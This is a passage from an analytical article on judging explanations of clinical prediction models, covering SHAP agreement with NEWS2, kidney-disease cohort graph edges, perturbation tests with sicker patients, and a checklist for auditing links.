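For transfers to intensive care, the list comes from NEWS2, a bedside warning score based mainly on vital signs. The lists included 31% of the influential events for long stays (2,257 of 7,296) and 27% for transfers (1,985 of 7,305). Huang and colleagues conclude that the explanations align well with clinical knowledge.

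They give no baseline for chance, so we can't tell whether 27% is high or low. Nurses record heart rate many times a day, while a patient may have only one or two lactate tests. Suppose 30 of the 100 events in a record are vital signs on the list. A method that picked events at random would score 30% on average, using no information about the model. If nurses had recorded half as many vital signs, 15 of 85 events would be on the list, and the same method would score 18%.

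The most common influential events fit this concern. Heart rate, temperature, systolic blood pressure and oxygen saturation account for 1,514 of the 1,985 matches for transfers, or 76%. Dividing the score by the listed events' share of the full records would correct for how often staff measure things. A score of 27% would be 2.7 times what chance would produce if listed events made up 10% of the records, but below chance if they made up 40%. Counting each kind of measurement only once per patient would also help.

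The list is a narrow standard. NEWS2 uses systolic blood pressure but not diastolic, so 272 influential diastolic readings count as mismatches, although the same cuff usually measures both. A high lactate would also count as a mismatch, even though it would worry most doctors.

The smaller model also seems to imitate the large model poorly on transfers. The published results are consistent with a test set of 487 patients in which the large model predicted four transfers and the smaller model reproduced one of them. SHAP explains the smaller model, so even a perfect match with the list would be little evidence of why the large model predicted the other three.

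### Checking the published kidney edges

Reviewers also can't judge a link between two events from a list of predictors. They have to assess each edge separately, and the cohort graph from Li and colleagues is a good example to try this on.

The reviewer first needs to know what the labels mean. Li and colleagues use FE for fluid and electrolyte disorders and MA for metabolic acidosis, while the feature list from Li and Padman uses FE for iron deficiency and MA for mineral and bone disorders. A nephrologist could approve an edge from stage 5 to FE while thinking of the wrong condition, because the edge would make sense either way. Failing kidneys disturb the body's fluids and salts, and iron deficiency is common in advanced kidney disease.

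The edge from stage 5 at one visit to stage 5 at the next is easy to accept. Li and Padman describe this stage as effectively irreversible, so a patient who has it in one three-month period should still have it in the next. But a nephrologist learns very little from this edge. Stage 5 is the last stage before a patient needs dialysis or a transplant, and that need is the outcome the model predicts, so the edge nearly restates the outcome. It would be more useful to know what moved a patient from stage 4 to stage 5, or why only 13% of the patients with a stage 5 entry went on to end-stage disease.

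The stage entries also don't fit the kidney measurements. Li and Padman define stage 4 as an eGFR of 15 to 29, with stage 5 below that. The patients who did not progress had an average eGFR of 22.8, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so most of them should have a stage 4 or stage 5 entry, but at most 43% do. If the entries followed eGFR, at least 57% of these patients would always have had values of about 30 or more, and the average could not be so low with so little spread. The entries may come partly from diagnosis codes, or some of the eGFR values may be poor estimates, so a patient without a stage 5 entry does not necessarily have better kidney function than a patient with one.

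The sign of an edge only reflects whether two contributions have the same sign, so the negative edge from stage 5 to heart failure does not mean that kidney failure protects the heart. But a reader could easily think it does, because Li and colleagues say that a negative edge represents an inverse relationship. That reading would conflict with medical knowledge. Healthy kidneys regulate the body's salt and water, and when they fail, fluid builds up and the heart has to work harder, so doctors expect more heart failure among these patients.

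The colours add to the confusion because Li and colleagues draw negative edges in red, while Li and Padman use red in one of their graphs for influences that increase risk. A nephrologist who read Li and colleagues' graph with Li and Padman's key would think that stage 5 increases the risk of heart failure, and would probably find the edge convincing.

To check whether there is any association to explain, a researcher could use the patients' records to compare new diagnoses of heart failure at t6 between patients with and without stage 5 at t5. There would be few cases. If the two conditions were unrelated, only about 28 of the 1,422 patients would have both at any point in the 24 months, and heart failure would first appear at t6 after stage 5 at t5 in even fewer. Heart failure was about equally common among patients who progressed (7%) and those who did not (9%).

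The edges from inpatient spending at t5 need a clinical event to explain them, such as an admission for bleeding that also lowered the patient's haemoglobin at t6. A reviewer with access to the claims could look up the reason for the admission. Because t5 covers months 15 to 18 and t6 covers months 18 to 21, the admission and the blood test could be one day or almost six months apart. A bleed explains a low haemoglobin a week later much better than one five months later.

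### Giving the model a sicker patient

Clinicians can review an edge's medical meaning without learning whether the model responds to illness as a doctor would expect. Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested this in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025) by changing patient data to represent sicker patients and running the models again.

The researchers started with records of real intensive-care patients who had survived and had healthy readings. They then moved one or more vital signs into a dangerous range for the full 48 hours and left the rest of the record unchanged. To simulate gradual deterioration, they also made small changes to a healthy record, each time in the direction that most increased the model's error. They produced 177,507 test cases in total for models that predict death in hospital. Two doctors estimated the risk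 for 18 of these cases, including all 12 that simulated gradual deterioration, and the researchers labelled the others using published ranges for healthy vital signs.

The models missed 66% of the injuries in these tests. When only one vital sign was critical, logistic regression and a standard LSTM each detected about 38% of cases. A channel-wise LSTM, which processes each vital sign separately before combining them, detected 22%. When breathing was very fast, it predicted an average risk of 0.05, below the alarm threshold of 0.22. Its prediction also barely changed when glucose or oxygen saturation became critical.

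Some predictions changed in the wrong direction. The Glasgow Coma Scale scores eye opening, movement and speech separately, and higher scores are better. For a patient with full marks for eyes and speech but no movement, the channel-wise LSTM predicted a 1% risk of death. When the movement score improved from 1 to 3, the predicted risk rose to 58%.

The figure of 66% probably overstates how often the models were wrong. The researchers labelled patients with persistently critical readings as deaths, but many people survive two days of high blood sugar, especially if all their other readings are healthy. Such patients may also be rare in the training data. The models' responses are still worrying, because a predicted risk that doesn't change as oxygen saturation falls is hard to defend, whatever the correct label.

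Tests of a traced edge start by changing an early value. Clinicians can make these tests stricter if, before seeing the result, they write down the direction and rough size of the change they expect, since it is much easier to explain a surprising result afterwards than to predict it.

### Questions for a cohort graph and for an alert

The kidney edges and the tests on sicker patients suggest seven questions to ask about any link. The evidence needed to answer them depends on whether the link comes from a cohort graph or one patient's alert.

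| Question | Cohort graph | One patient's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Do the order and delay make sense? | In how many patients did the earlier event really come first, and by how long? | What are the exact times on the chart? |
| Is the direction right? | Is the later finding more common in patients with the earlier one? | Did this patient's readings change in the expected direction? |
| Is there a known mechanism? | Does research on other patients support the link? | Does the mechanism fit this patient's illness? |
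| Did staff measure both values? | How many patients have two real measurements? | Is each value a recent reading from a working sensor? |
| Did a treatment come in between? | How often could a treatment explain the link? | What did staff give, and why? |
| Does the link survive retraining? | Do other versions of the model produce the same edge? | Have the developers checked stability for single patients? |
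| Does the model respond to the early value? | For how many patients does changing it move the prediction as expected? | Does changing it move this patient's prediction as expected? |

People auditing a cohort graph have time to look for these answers. They might read the records of the 50 patients with the strongest edge from inpatient spending to haemoglobin. If 35 had been in hospital with a bleed, the auditors could describe the edge in terms of bleeding and suggest adding that to the model as a feature. If the 50 had nothing in common except large bills, the edge would be a poor basis for a clinical theory.

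A clinician responding to an alert has minutes to judge a pathway for one patient. Suppose the alert for the ward patient described earlier included a link from lactate at 20.4 hours to breathing rate at 25.8 hours. The order is right, and there is a possible mechanism, because people breathe faster when acid builds up in the blood. But the rule only requires a lactate above 1.4, a value most laboratories would consider normal, so the clinician needs the actual result. A lactate of 1.5 would make the mechanism unlikely, while 5 would fit it well.

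The clinician would also check why the patient is receiving more oxygen, and whether staff gave a drug or fluids in the five hours between the two readings. A nurse can take a minute to recount the patient's breaths. If the patient really is breathing fast, staff should respond straight away, even if they doubt the link to lactate.

Nobody at the bedside can retrain a model, so the developers have to answer that question in advance. They could train 20 versions and show, beside each link, how many of them produced it for this patient. A link that appeared in 18 of the 20 would deserve more attention than one that appeared in 4. The software could also automatically rerun the prediction with a normal lactate and show both risks. Staff would need to understand that the second risk describes how the model behaves and does not predict what would happen if they treated the lactate.

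Clinicians may rightly judge the same link differently for a cohort and for a single patient. A link from high lactate to fast breathing may be rare in the cohort but well supported for one patient, whose chart shows the high lactate first, then the fast breathing, and no treatment in between. Even if the link is common in the cohort, it may be wrong for a patient whose breathing sped up because of pain.

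### Why a plausible story is weak evidence

Most of the diagnoses in the kidney table are medically related. Diabetes damages kidneys, failing kidneys cause anaemia, and anaemia strains the heart. A nephrologist could probably explain most chains of these diagnoses, including ones drawn at random.

A rough calculation shows how little a plausible story adds. Suppose that half of all traces are faithful, and that a nephrologist finds 90% of the faithful ones and 70% of the unfaithful ones plausible. Out of 100 traces, 45 would be both faithful and plausible, and 35 would be plausible but unfaithful. The chance that a plausible trace is faithful would then be

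$$\frac{45}{45+35}\approx 56\%$$

which is barely better than the 50% we started with. Now suppose that 90% of faithful traces and 20% of unfaithful ones pass a test in which someone changes the early value. A trace that passes would have a 45 ÷ (45 + 10) ≈ 82% chance of being faithful. The percentages are invented, but a review can only separate faithful traces from unfaithful ones if reviewers reject many of the unfaithful ones.

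A reviewer can easily accept either a high or a low white-cell count as a sign of risk. In Zilker and colleagues' plot, low counts raise the risk. They explain that a high count can be a sign of the body's response to sepsis, and that a low count can mean the infection has overwhelmed the immune system. Both are true, so a plot in which high counts raised the risk would have seemed just as reasonable.

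An implausible link can be more informative than a plausible one because it gives the reviewer something specific to investigate. It may come from a coding error, a confusing display or a real pattern of care, such as the rapid treatment of asthma patients that made asthma look protective. Removing the link from the graph because it looks wrong would hide the problem and leave the model unchanged.

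Researchers could include fake traces to test how well clinicians' approval indicates that a trace is accurate. For each kidney patient, they could prepare one graph from the model and another with the same features but randomly rearranged links. Nephrologists would rate both without knowing which was which. If the real graphs averaged 4.2 out of 5 and the fake ones 4.1, the high ratings would be almost no evidence that the real graphs describe the model. The same control would help researchers interpret the clinicians' high ratings of TI-SAE's pattern labels.
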